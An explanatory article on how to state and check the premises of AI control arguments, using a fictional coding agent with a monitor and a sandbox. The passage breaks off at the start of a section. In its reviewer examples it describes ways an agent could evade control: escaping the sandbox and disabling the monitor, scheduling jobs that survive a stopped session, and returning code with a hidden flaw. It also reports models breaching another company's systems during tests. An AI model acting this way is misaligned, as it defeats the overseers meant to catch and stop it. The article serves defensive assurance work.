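# Separating verified from assumed premises in AI control arguments

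## Control arguments and the premises they need

A control argument is an argument that safeguards would prevent an AI system from doing serious harm even if it tried. Typical safeguards are software that monitors the system's actions, limits on what its accounts can reach, and barriers between it and the rest of a company's network. AI developers use control arguments to justify running very capable systems inside their own companies. These arguments appeal to developers because, as long as the safeguards work, they don't have to establish whether the system has good intentions.

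Whether a control argument holds depends on its premises, the statements that must be true for it to reach its conclusion. Developers have tested some of these premises and stated others without testing them, and some rest only on habit or an old design document. The sentence "The monitor reviews all agent activity" reads the same whether an engineer tested it last week or wrote it from memory a year ago. A reader who cannot tell tested premises from untested ones cannot judge how much to trust the conclusion.

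### The system and its safeguards

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards institute, defines an AI agent as at least one generative model, like the ones behind chatbots, combined with scaffolding software that gives it tools to act. A coding agent, for example, reads a codebase, edits files, runs the result, looks at the errors and tries again. A session is one such run, from the first instruction to the last action. An agent may also start sub-agents to do parts of the work, and a company may let them all run with little or no human oversight.

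A monitor is a model, program or person that reviews an AI system's outputs or actions for signs of harm. Its performance depends on its coverage and recall. Coverage is the share of the system's activity that the monitor sees. Recall is the share it flags of the harmful activity it sees. If a monitor sees 90 of every 100 harmful sessions and flags 80% of those, it flags 72 and leaves 28 unflagged.

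Monitoring can cover nearly all activity and still miss the activity that causes harm. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its monitoring. However, its reasoning monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests during which its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

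An agent's permissions are what a policy allows it to do. NIST's glossary defines this idea, under *privilege*, as authorised behaviour that an authority sets and writes into policy or rules. An agent's effective permissions are everything it can do with the accounts, keys and tools within its reach, whether or not the policy allows it. If an engineer has left a password in a file that the agent may read, the agent's effective permissions include everything the password gives access to.

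NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* defines a sandbox as a restricted environment that blocks software from all system resources except those it is authorised to use. Sandboxes are one way to isolate an AI system from networks, machines and data it should not reach. Few working sandboxes are completely sealed. A coding agent's sandbox is built with openings so that the agent can fetch code and return its work, and the isolation is only as good as the control over those openings.

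### Four kinds of safety argument

Control arguments usually appear as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which ties the case to "a given application in a given environment". A sound case for an agent that writes tests inside a sandbox therefore does not show that the same agent is safe with access to live customer systems.

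*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, like a robber who is an infant and cannot yet walk. In a control argument, the restrictions around the system prevent a catastrophe, as jail stops a robber who could otherwise steal the diamond. In a trustworthiness argument, the system could cause a catastrophe but reliably will not, like a robber firmly committed to the law. In a deference argument, a credible AI adviser judges the system safe, just as the diamond's owner might rely on the word of a security manager whom the owner has good reason to believe.

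These arguments need different evidence. An inability argument has to hold even if the model runs on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power, so the details of the company's monitoring matter little. A trustworthiness argument has to rule out a model that behaves well in tests but badly once it has a real opportunity. A control argument avoids that problem by assuming that the untrusted model pursues its best available strategy for causing harm, but it depends on a long list of facts about one company's machines, accounts and staff.

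Clymer and colleagues set out the steps of such an argument. A red team, made up of people or models that attack a safeguard to find its weaknesses, lists the strategies an untrusted model could use to get past the restrictions. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that any model able to carry out those strategies would pass. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after extra training to bring out its abilities. The model must keep failing them throughout the deployment window, the period during which the system will run, and the red team must be about as good as the model at thinking up attacks. The developer must also have secured the model's weights, the numerical files that make up the model, because a thief could run them without any safeguards.

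Any of these steps can be an unchecked premise. In a worked illustration by Clymer and colleagues, a watchdog model reviews the agent's actions, and the argument assumes the watchdog is reliable. They noted that the developer would have to justify this assumption with a separate trustworthiness argument. They also doubted that a red team could always keep up with the model. The red team has an advantage because it knows the countermeasures and can try again after each failure, but a system with superhuman abilities might devise plans that no red team had considered.

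In 2024 this was mostly preparation for later systems. AISI then held that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. Inability was still the main argument in November 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to miclchen, in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, a personal newsletter, METR relied chiefly on a finding that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 2 hours 40 minutes, well short of what autonomous AI research would require. Such findings become less reassuring as models improve. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now treats control as a separate question, namely whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.

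The question is practical because developers already use their most capable models internally as agents to write code, run experiments and train or monitor other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that such agents may have access to model weights, production code and the means to start training runs. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production codebases, according to the company's August 2026 Risk Report, as cited in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

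Anthropic has since published control arguments in its risk reports. In October 2025 it released a pilot report on sabotage risk, with reviews by an internal team and by METR. Its February 2026 Risk Report gives the company's account of how it monitors internal use, and in an April 2026 update it assessed monitoring and security separately from the alignment of its models. These documents mix control arguments with claims about the models' character, so readers have to separate the two. Outsiders have begun to do this. METR's *Updates* list reviews of Anthropic's reports from October 2025 to November 2026. California's law SB 53 adds a legal reason to get the premises right, since it requires frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

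### A running example

Real control arguments run to many pages, and a small invented one is easier to take apart. Suppose that a company runs a coding agent on its own codebase, inside a sandbox, with a monitor reviewing its sessions. The company and the agent are fictional, and so are their numbers. The company's claim is that the agent will not do serious damage outside its sandbox even if it tries. The argument has seven premises:

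- **P1.** The settings running are the settings described.
- **P2.** Every session reaches the monitor.
- **P3.** The monitor flags a harmful session it sees.
- **P4.** The attacks used to measure P3 resemble what a model would do.
- **P5.** Someone acts on a flag before harm is done.
- **P6.** The agent holds only its listed permissions.
- **P7.** The sandbox has no unlisted route out.

P2 to P5 together make up monitoring. If all four are true, someone stops a harmful session in time, even if the agent could have got out. P6 and P7 make up confinement. If both are true, the agent has no means of doing serious damage outside, even if nobody is watching. Either line of defence is enough alone, and both need P1, because every test and every design document concerns the system as described. In logical form, the claim follows if

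P1 and [(P2 and P3 and P4 and P5) or (P6 and P7)].

The formula also shows that if P1 is false, the rest of the argument can't be relied on. If P1 is true, the argument fails only when at least one monitoring premise and at least one confinement premise are false. There are eight such pairs. For example, P5 and P7 are both false if the agent finds a way out and the reviewer doesn't open the alert until the next morning.

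P4 differs from the other premises because it concerns the evidence for P3, not the monitor itself. The monitor might catch every real attack even if the company tested it on unrealistic ones, but the company would then be right only by luck. P4 is still needed because without it the test results give no good reason to believe P3.

P5 depends on an unstated comparison of speeds. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, built a larger example of this kind, a generic internal coding agent whose safeguards they reconstructed from public documents and listed as assumptions. One weak point they found was a 30-minute monitoring delay, given how quickly an agent can act. Monitoring with that delay could still prevent damage that would take a day, but it would be too late for damage that would take five minutes.

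The all-or-nothing wording of the premises is a simplification too. Real monitors miss things, so a realistic P3 would have to include a failure rate, and the two lines of defence would then reduce the risk without removing it. Suppose monitoring fails to stop 28 in 100 harmful sessions and confinement fails in 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in about 0.28% of harmful sessions. If every session that escapes the sandbox also evades the monitor, the figure is 1%. An agent able to do one may well be able to do the other, so a company that multiplies the two rates has added an eighth premise, that the failures are independent.

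### Four statuses for a premise

Each premise has one of four statuses. A premise is verified if someone has checked it by a test, inspection or proof that could have shown it false, and the scope and date of the check are stated. It is attested if the developer has stated that it is true but no one independent has checked it. It is assumed if the argument relies on it without any check, whether or not anyone has written it down. It is refuted if a check or an incident has shown it to be false.

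Carlucci and colleagues used a similar but coarser scale. They derived requirements from developers' published frameworks and marked each as evidenced, violated or unknown. Where their analysis relied on a control that outsiders could not verify, they treated that reliance as something the developer should disclose. Splitting "unknown" into attested and assumed is useful because the remedies differ. Someone vouches for an attested premise and can produce the evidence, but an assumed premise may have no one responsible for it.

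"Verified" means little without a scope and a date. If the fictional company starts 500 sessions from its standard coding tool on 3 March and finds all 500 in the monitor's log, it has verified only that sessions from that tool, in that version, reached the monitor on that day. Recording the result as "P2: verified" would omit those limits. Even within them, a clean run of 500 random sessions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 0.6%. That bound doesn't apply to sessions in which an agent is trying to avoid the monitor, because they are very different from random ones.

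A test can cover less than the premise it is used to support. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 METR examined part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found that it missed all sub-agent calls, as well as traffic from outside the company's Claude Code tool. A test that ran only ordinary Claude Code sessions could have passed without revealing either gap.

Dates matter because the system keeps changing, sometimes for the better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded its monitoring to most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents, so METR's March findings may no longer describe the current system. The company's statement is an attested premise until someone independent checks it, and even if confirmed, "most" would not satisfy the "every" in P2.

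A false premise can go undetected for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a disclosure in the August 2026 Risk Report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on contractor chats for eleven months. The company had believed the filters were on, so the premise that failed was the equivalent of P1, although these filters guard against misuse by people rather than against an agent acting on its own.

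A premise list is a table that records each premise with its status, evidence, scope, date, owner and the claims that depend on it. Reviewers add defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. For example, "the log may drop sessions that crash" is a defeater for the company's test of P2. It does not refute P2, but someone now has to check whether the log drops those sessions.

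## Writing the argument so that each premise shows its status

Safety engineers usually write long arguments in notations that give each part its own box or label, because a sentence of ordinary prose can mix a claim, its evidence and a guess. These notations clearly show what an author has openly assumed. They are less good at showing which of the other claims someone has checked, so a control argument also needs a premise list.

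### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York created Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to draw arguments as diagrams. It is now common in high-risk industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case written in GSN. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six main elements. The examples below concern P2 of the fictional company's argument, the premise that every session reaches the monitor.

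| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | "Every session reaches the monitor" |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a claim to the claims supporting it | "Argument over each tool that can start a session" |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | "Log comparison, 3 March" |
| Context | Information that fixes the meaning or scope of a claim | "List of tools that can start a session" |
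| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | "The log keeps sessions that crash" |
| Justification | A reason for wording a claim or choosing a strategy in this way | "Each tool sends its sessions to the monitor by a different route" |

In the diagram, a line with a solid arrowhead runs from a claim to whatever supports it, and a line with a hollow arrowhead attaches context, an assumption or a justification. The diagram may not contain loops, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly. A control argument can easily break this rule by citing months without an alert as evidence that the monitor works, because those months are reassuring only if it does.

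The Working Group defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it, so P1, the premise that the settings running are the settings described, belongs at the top. An author can also put a hollow diamond under a claim to show that the argument for it is undeveloped.

The notation is less informative about evidence. A solution is a noun phrase such as "Log comparison, 3 March", which doesn't state what the comparison found or which software it covered. A claim that rests on a thorough test therefore looks the same as one that rests on a report nobody has read. The Working Group warns that using GSN does not by itself establish that an argument is true.

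Alternatives also need care in GSN, because a goal with two strategies under it depends on both. In the fictional company's argument, either monitoring or confinement is enough alone. If the company drew these as two strategies under its main claim, a reader would conclude that a failure in either one would defeat the whole argument. The company has to state in the diagram's text that either one is enough.

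### Assurance claim points

Richard Hawkins and colleagues developed the assurance claim point, now part of GSN, to show how much confidence each link in the diagram deserves. It is a small black square on a link or a piece of evidence, and it refers the reader to a separate argument for trusting that link or evidence.

Suppose the company's red team has staged 200 attacks and the monitor has flagged 160. A square on the test report would lead to reasons for believing the report, such as how the team counted a flag. A square on the line between the report and P3, the premise that the monitor flags harmful sessions, would lead to reasons for thinking the result bears on real attacks. Those reasons are the case for P4, the premise that the staged attacks resemble what a model would do. Reviewers easily confuse the two kinds of reasons. The Working Group notes that people often challenge valid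 evidence when they really doubt what the author inferred from it.

Some engineers see no need for a separate confidence argument. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) holds that confidence in the conclusion follows automatically if the author has justified every premise and inference. The disagreement is mostly about where to write the reasons down, because under either approach someone has to explain why 200 staged attacks are a fair test. The practical danger is a link with neither a square nor a justification, which a reviewer should treat as an assumed premise.

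### Status labels in the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that sets software standards, publishes a specification that lets different software tools exchange arguments of this kind. According to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), the current formal version is 2.3, from October 2023, and a beta of version 2.4 came out in September 2026. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.3* gives every claim one of six declarations:

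- **Asserted.** This is the default. The author states the claim, and readers can expect to find support for it.
- **Needs support.** The author has yet to supply further argument.
- **Assumed.** The author takes the claim to be true and offers no support.
- **Axiomatic.** The author declares the claim true as an axiom, so it needs no further argument.
- **Defeated.** Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has defeated the claim.
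- **As cited.** The claim cites another claim and takes its status from that one.

None of the six labels means that someone has checked the claim. "Assumed" has nearly the same meaning as in a premise list, and "defeated" corresponds to "refuted". "Asserted" is harder to interpret because it is the default, so it covers a claim that an independent team tested last week, a claim that a manager vouches for, and a claim whose author has not yet supported it. "Axiomatic" suits a definition or a fact of arithmetic, but it deserves suspicion in a control argument because no statement about a company's accounts and networks is an axiom.

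The "as cited" label is useful because it shows where a control argument may rest on another team's assumption. For example, the argument might rely on the security team's claim that nobody can steal the model's weights, when the security team has only assumed this.

OMG also treats every link between claims, or between evidence and a claim, as an assertion with its own declaration. The company can therefore record its red-team result as evidence and mark the link from that result to P3 as assumed. Proposed changes to version 2.3 would add separate symbols for "and" and "or", so the company could draw monitoring and confinement as alternatives.

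### Deductive steps in Assurance 2.0

An author can correctly label every premise they write down and still leave one out. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby addressed this problem in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter assurance cases. Their method builds a case from claims, evidence and arguments. Each argument step connects a parent claim to one or more subclaims and usually to a side-claim, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes as an additional justification or assumption supporting the step.

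Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) recommends the method for frontier AI and summarises its rules. Each step should be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if the subclaims and the side-claim are all true. If an author can't achieve this, they must label the step inductive and treat it with special care. Every branch has to end in evidence, an assumption or a residual risk that the case openly acknowledges.

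The rule exposes a gap in the fictional company's argument. The company says that if the agent holds only its listed permissions (P6) and the sandbox has no unlisted route out (P7), the agent cannot do serious damage outside. To test whether this step is deductive, a reviewer looks for a situation in which P6 and P7 are true and the conclusion is false. There is an obvious one. The agent's job is to return code to the company, so it could return code with a hidden flaw through a listed route, using only listed permissions, and the company might then run that code on live systems. The step needs another premise:

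- **P8.** The agent cannot do serious damage through its listed permissions and routes.

Confinement now holds only if P6, P7 and P8 are all true. The rest of the company's formula stays the same.

We can divide P5, the premise that someone acts on a flag before harm is done, in the same way. The company's support for P5 is that a reviewer stops every flagged session within 15 minutes. P5 follows from this only if no session can do serious damage in those 15 minutes.

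The evidence for a premise needs similar treatment. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim, about what a test found, from a useful claim, about what the finding means. For P2, the measured claim is that all 500 sessions started on 3 March appear in the monitor's log. The useful claim is that sessions from the standard coding tool reach the monitor. To infer the second from the first, the company must assume that the 500 sessions were typical and that the monitor reads whatever appears in its log. An author who writes only the useful claim, with the test report beneath it, hides both assumptions.

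An easy way to satisfy the rule is to add a side-claim that the subclaims are sufficient. This makes the step deductive, but it only moves the doubt into the side-claim. It still helps, because the doubt is now stated in its own sentence, with a status and an owner, and a reviewer can ask for the evidence.

Aviation gives some reason to think that missing premises matter more than badly checked ones. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the earlier task of showing that the requirements covered every hazard. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor. Checking the software against its requirements could not have revealed that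 omission. But aircraft software is far better understood than an AI model, so AI developers can't expect their checks to be as reliable.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under the rules of Assurance 2.0, one unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported.

### A test for "verified"

Since neither GSN nor OMG's declarations include a mark for a checked premise, a premise list has to define one. A premise counts as verified only if its entry answers five questions:

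1. What did the check examine?
2. Which version of the system did it cover?
3. Who carried it out?
4. When?
5. What result would have refuted the premise?

The fifth question catches the most mistakes. Suppose an engineer checks P7 by reading the sandbox's design document and finding no unlisted routes. No fact about the running sandbox could have changed that result, so P7 remains unverified. The log comparison for P2 is a real check because one missing session would have disproved the premise.

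The third question matters because a team that tests its own work has a motive to stop at the first good result. It also matters to outsiders, who should treat a premise as attested if they have only the company's word that the test took place, even if the company lists it as "verified".

Existing tools can record most of these answers. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.1* provides optional fields for the version and date of each piece of evidence, and ways to record the people and activities involved. Authors can also add their own fields, and could use one for the refuting result.

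### The running example as a premise list

Here is the fictional company's argument with every column filled in. P2 and P5 are now split in two, because the company has different evidence for each part. P3 now gives a rate in place of the claim that the monitor flags everything, because the monitor missed 40 of 200 staged attacks.

| Premise | Status | Evidence | Scope | Date | Owner | Dependent claims |
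|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P1.** The settings running are the settings described | Attested | Signed statement by the platform lead | Release 4.1 | 12 January | Platform lead | Monitoring and confinement |
| **P2a.** Every session from the standard coding tool reaches the monitor | Verified | Audit team found 500 of 500 sessions in the log; one missing session would have refuted it | Random, ordinary sessions on release 4.2 | 3 March | Monitoring lead | Monitoring |
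| **P2b.** Every other session, including those of sub-agents, reaches the monitor | Assumed | None | No check | No check | Nobody | Monitoring |
| **P3.** The monitor flags at least 70% of attacks like the red team's | Verified | Red team staged 200 attacks and the monitor flagged 160; fewer than 140 would have refuted it | Monitor version 2 on release 4.1 | 14 February | Monitoring lead | Monitoring |
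| **P4.** The red team's attacks resemble what a model would do | Assumed | None | No check | No check | Red-team lead | Monitoring, through P3 |
| **P5a.** A reviewer stops every flagged session within 15 minutes | Attested | Statement by the security lead | Working hours only | 20 January | Security lead | Monitoring |
| **P5b.** No session can do serious damage within 15 minutes of a flag | Assumed | None | No check | No check | Nobody | Monitoring |
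| **P6.** The agent holds only its listed permissions | Assumed | None; nobody has compared the list with the agent's accounts | No check | No check | Access manager | Confinement |
| **P7.** The sandbox has no unlisted route out | Attested | Design document from the infrastructure team | Sandbox as designed | 12 January | Infrastructure lead | Confinement |
| **P8.** The agent cannot do serious damage through its listed permissions and routes | Assumed | None | No check | No check | Nobody | Confinement |

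The company has verified two of the ten entries. Both concern monitoring, which also depends on three assumed premises, P2b, P4 and P5b. Confinement depends on two assumed premises, P6 and P8, and has no verified ones. So the company cannot yet support its main claim with either line of defence, although a prose version of the same argument could truthfully mention 500 logged sessions and 160 flagged attacks.

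Some problems appear only when a reader compares rows. The platform lead's statement about P1 covers release 4.1, but the audit in March ran on release 4.2. Nobody has vouched for the newer release's settings, so P1 is only assumed for that release. The security lead's statement about P5a covers working hours, but the agent may run all night. Three premises have no owner, so no one would notice if they stopped being true.

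Because P3 now allows for missed attacks, monitoring can't support a claim that serious damage will not happen. Only confinement could support a claim that strong, and the list includes less evidence for confinement than for anything else.

### Do structured arguments improve safety?

Critics such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson object that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI control, has a similar worry about frontier AI. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

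A second objection is that safety cases turn into paperwork. Engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning a document that merely confirms what its authors had already decided. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) accept in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that this is a known risk, and they point to the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

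Feakins and colleagues, who favour safety cases, think that current work on frontier AI could fall into this trap. They object that AI developers write the case after building the model, so it amounts to saying that nobody found a problem in testing. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it stayed in the air during tests. They direct this criticism at Clymer and colleagues, whose framework focuses on the decision to deploy. They also found a published AI safety case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Its author assumed the inference from evidence to claim without listing it as a premise.

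They reply that Greenblatt has described a badly done safety case, and that a good one gathers evidence about risks from the start of development, which is close to what he wants. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the charge of bias by asking reviewers to seek contrary evidence and write counter-cases, and by requiring an answer to every defeater. The GSN standard likewise recommends that authors and reviewers challenge an argument while they write, approve and maintain it.

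These replies explain how a careful team could avoid the problems, but they don't show that teams do avoid them or that systems with safety cases have fewer accidents. Habli and colleagues concede that critics have found no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, citing Leveson's 2011 paper and a 2017 study by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill of what it means for an assurance case to work. They write that industries adopt safety cases because the approach looks sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown its value. Their concession carries some weight because they have developed several safety-case methods themselves.

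The long use of safety cases does not prove that they improve safety either. The UK nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas did so after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Each industry was responding to a disaster that probably prompted other reforms too, so it is hard to tell how much safety cases contributed to its later safety record.

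The objection about bias applies less strongly to a premise list than to the argument built on it. A company can fill in the list without first deciding that its system is safe, and an entry marked "assumed" is just as useful to a reader who believes the system is dangerous. Following Greenblatt's advice to collect evidence also means working out which evidence is missing, and the assumed rows are a reasonable place to start. The objection about paperwork applies fully to the list. An owner can write "verified" in a table as easily as in a report, so someone else has to read the answers to the five questions and be free to change the status.

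## Finding the premises nobody wrote down

A premise list records only the premises someone has thought of. The fictional company's list grew from seven entries to ten when a reviewer questioned its reasoning, and the list doesn't show whether any premises are still missing. Two aerospace accidents illustrate how a heavily documented project can depend on a premise its reviewers never see.

### Ariane 5 and Nimrod

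On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software in the unit that measured the rocket's movements. Engineers had taken this software almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a whole number, and too large a value would shut the computer down. The designers had identified seven variables that could cause this error. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value passed the limit. The backup unit had failed 0.05 seconds earlier because it ran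 the same software.

The project's partners had agreed to leave those variables unprotected. But the source code contained no explanation, and the Board concluded that the amount of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. The design also rested on the broader premise that failures would be random hardware faults. A backup can cover those, but it can't help with a design error that both units share.

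*The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency, lists fourteen items. One is to "identify all implicit assumptions made by the code and its justification documents" about the values that equipment supplies, and to check them against the limits on that equipment's use. Another is to have reviewers from outside the project judge the substance of an argument, instead of confirming that someone carried out the checks. An AI developer that reuses a monitor could also miss an implicit assumption, because a monitor built for one model may have a limit, such as a maximum session length, that the next model exceeds.

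The Nimrod accident involved a belief that almost everyone shared. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. In his 2017 speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave, the judge who had led the inquiry, recalled that the manufacturers took four years to write the safety case and that the customer signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

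The inquiry published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the safety case left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fatal hazard was among those nobody had properly dealt with. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which would make an open hazard only unfinished paperwork.

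Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the people who fly and maintain an aircraft to have a major role in writing its case. Hardly any of the Nimrod's engineers and crews had known that the aircraft had a safety case. A company whose agent has run for months without an incident could easily assume that the agent is safe, and the engineers who use it every day may know of problems that the people writing the control argument don't.

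### Searching the argument

The simplest search method is to negate each premise in turn. The reviewer describes a specific way the premise could be false and checks whether the conclusion would still hold. If it wouldn't, the argument needs that premise. Otherwise, something else must be supporting the conclusion, and the reviewer writes down what it is.

Take P7, the company's premise that the sandbox has no unlisted route out. By the company's formula, its main claim survives if P7 is false, because monitoring would still catch the agent. The reviewer now has to say where the unlisted route leads. Suppose it leads to the server that runs the monitor. An agent that got out could switch the monitor off, and both lines of defence would fail together. The claim therefore survives only with another premise:

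- **P9.** An agent that escapes the sandbox cannot switch off or alter the monitor.

The specific description made the difference. A reviewer who had only marked P7 as false and recalculated the formula would have found nothing wrong.

Eliminative argumentation is a more systematic method. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. An analyst lists the reasons to doubt a claim and becomes more confident in the claim by eliminating them. The method sorts these defeaters by what they attack. The company's P3, a detection rate of at least 70% based on the red team's test, could face three kinds:

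- A **rebutting** defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. For example, a second test might have found that the monitor flagged only half of similar attacks.
- An **undermining** defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. The red team might have counted flags that the monitor raised after the session had ended.
- An **undercutting** defeater accepts the evidence but questions what follows from it. The red team tested release 4.1, and the agent now runs on release 4.2.

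Undercutting defeaters are the most useful for finding missing premises, because the author has usually assumed that they are false. Here the company has assumed that the new release didn't make the monitor less effective.

The analyst then tries to eliminate each defeater with further evidence, looks for reasons to doubt that evidence, and continues until the remaining doubts are small enough to accept openly. The result is a count, such as eight defeaters eliminated out of ten. This count can mislead because it depends on how hard the analyst looked. A team that found three defeaters and eliminated all of them may understand its system less well than a team that found ten and eliminated eight.

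Reviewers can also work from a list of known errors in reasoning. In 2006, William Greenwell, John Knight, Michael Holloway and Jacob Pease published *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, written for engineers with no training in logic. They based it on general lists of fallacies and a survey of real safety arguments. The reviewer compares each step of an argument with the list and, when a step matches a fallacy, writes down what would have to be true for that step to be sound.

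Several of their fallacies could easily appear in a control argument. One is arguing from ignorance, as when an author treats months without an alert as evidence of safety. Another is fallacious composition, where an author infers that a whole system is safe because each part is. Checking an argument against a list like this is quick, but it can't reveal facts about the company's network that are missing from the argument.

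### Searching the plan behind it

Intelligence analysts have a similar problem, because a whole team can share a belief that no report states. They use a technique called the key assumptions check, which the CIA described in *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009):

1. Write down the team's current conclusion where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise that must be true for the conclusion to hold, including the unstated ones.
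3. Ask of each premise why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. Keep the premises that the conclusion needs, and note what information would cast doubt on them.

The primer's example is the 2002 sniper shootings around Washington. Investigators looked for a lone white man in a white van, but the killers were two Black men in a blue car. Each detail in the investigators' description was an assumption that someone could have questioned. The check works best when an outsider takes part, since colleagues who have worked together for years tend to find the same things obvious.

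RAND, a US research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army in the early 1990s. Planners start with a written plan and look for its load-bearing assumptions, RAND's term for those whose failure would force a major change to the plan. They then work out which of these could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose signposts, which are early signs that it is failing. They also choose shaping actions to make failure less likely and hedging actions to prepare for it.

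The fictional company could apply this method to P5a, its 15-minute limit for stopping a flagged session, which the security lead has vouched for only during working hours. The first overnight session would be a signpost. A rule against overnight sessions would be a shaping action, and an automatic stop for sessions flagged at night would be a hedging action. Unlike the other methods, this one produces a plan for each premise as well as a list of premises.

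### Starting from the failure

People often find it easier to explain a failure than to predict one. The psychologist Gary Klein built the premortem on this observation. Before a project begins, its leader asks the team to imagine that it has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the leader has recorded them all, and the team looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Writing alone first helps because people who have already heard their manager's opinion may drop an awkward idea. Someone in the company's infrastructure team might know something no design document would mention, such as that engineers open temporary network routes while fixing faults and sometimes forget to close them.

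System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, also starts from the harm but leaves less to the imagination. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, developed it at MIT. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The analysis has four steps:

1. State the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a set of controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
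3. For each command, ask whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or lets it run too long.
4. Work out how each of these could come about, and how a correct command could fail to have its intended effect.

In the company's system, the loss is serious damage outside the sandbox, the reviewer is a controller, and the monitor's flags are feedback. One of the reviewer's commands is to stop a session. The third step reveals some familiar problems, such as a command that comes too late, which P5 already covers. It also reveals that stopping a harmless session halfway through a database change could itself do damage, which the company hadn't considered.

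The fourth step reveals a missing premise. Suppose the reviewer stops the session within two minutes, but the agent had already scheduled a job to run at midnight. The session ends and the job still runs. P5 concerns how quickly someone acts, and the company has taken for granted that the action works:

- **P10.** Stopping a session also stops everything that the session has started.

P9 and P10 both go on the premise list as assumed, with no evidence and no owner. Monitoring now depends on five assumed premises (P2b, P4, P5b, P9 and P10), up from three.

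### Whether the methods find more

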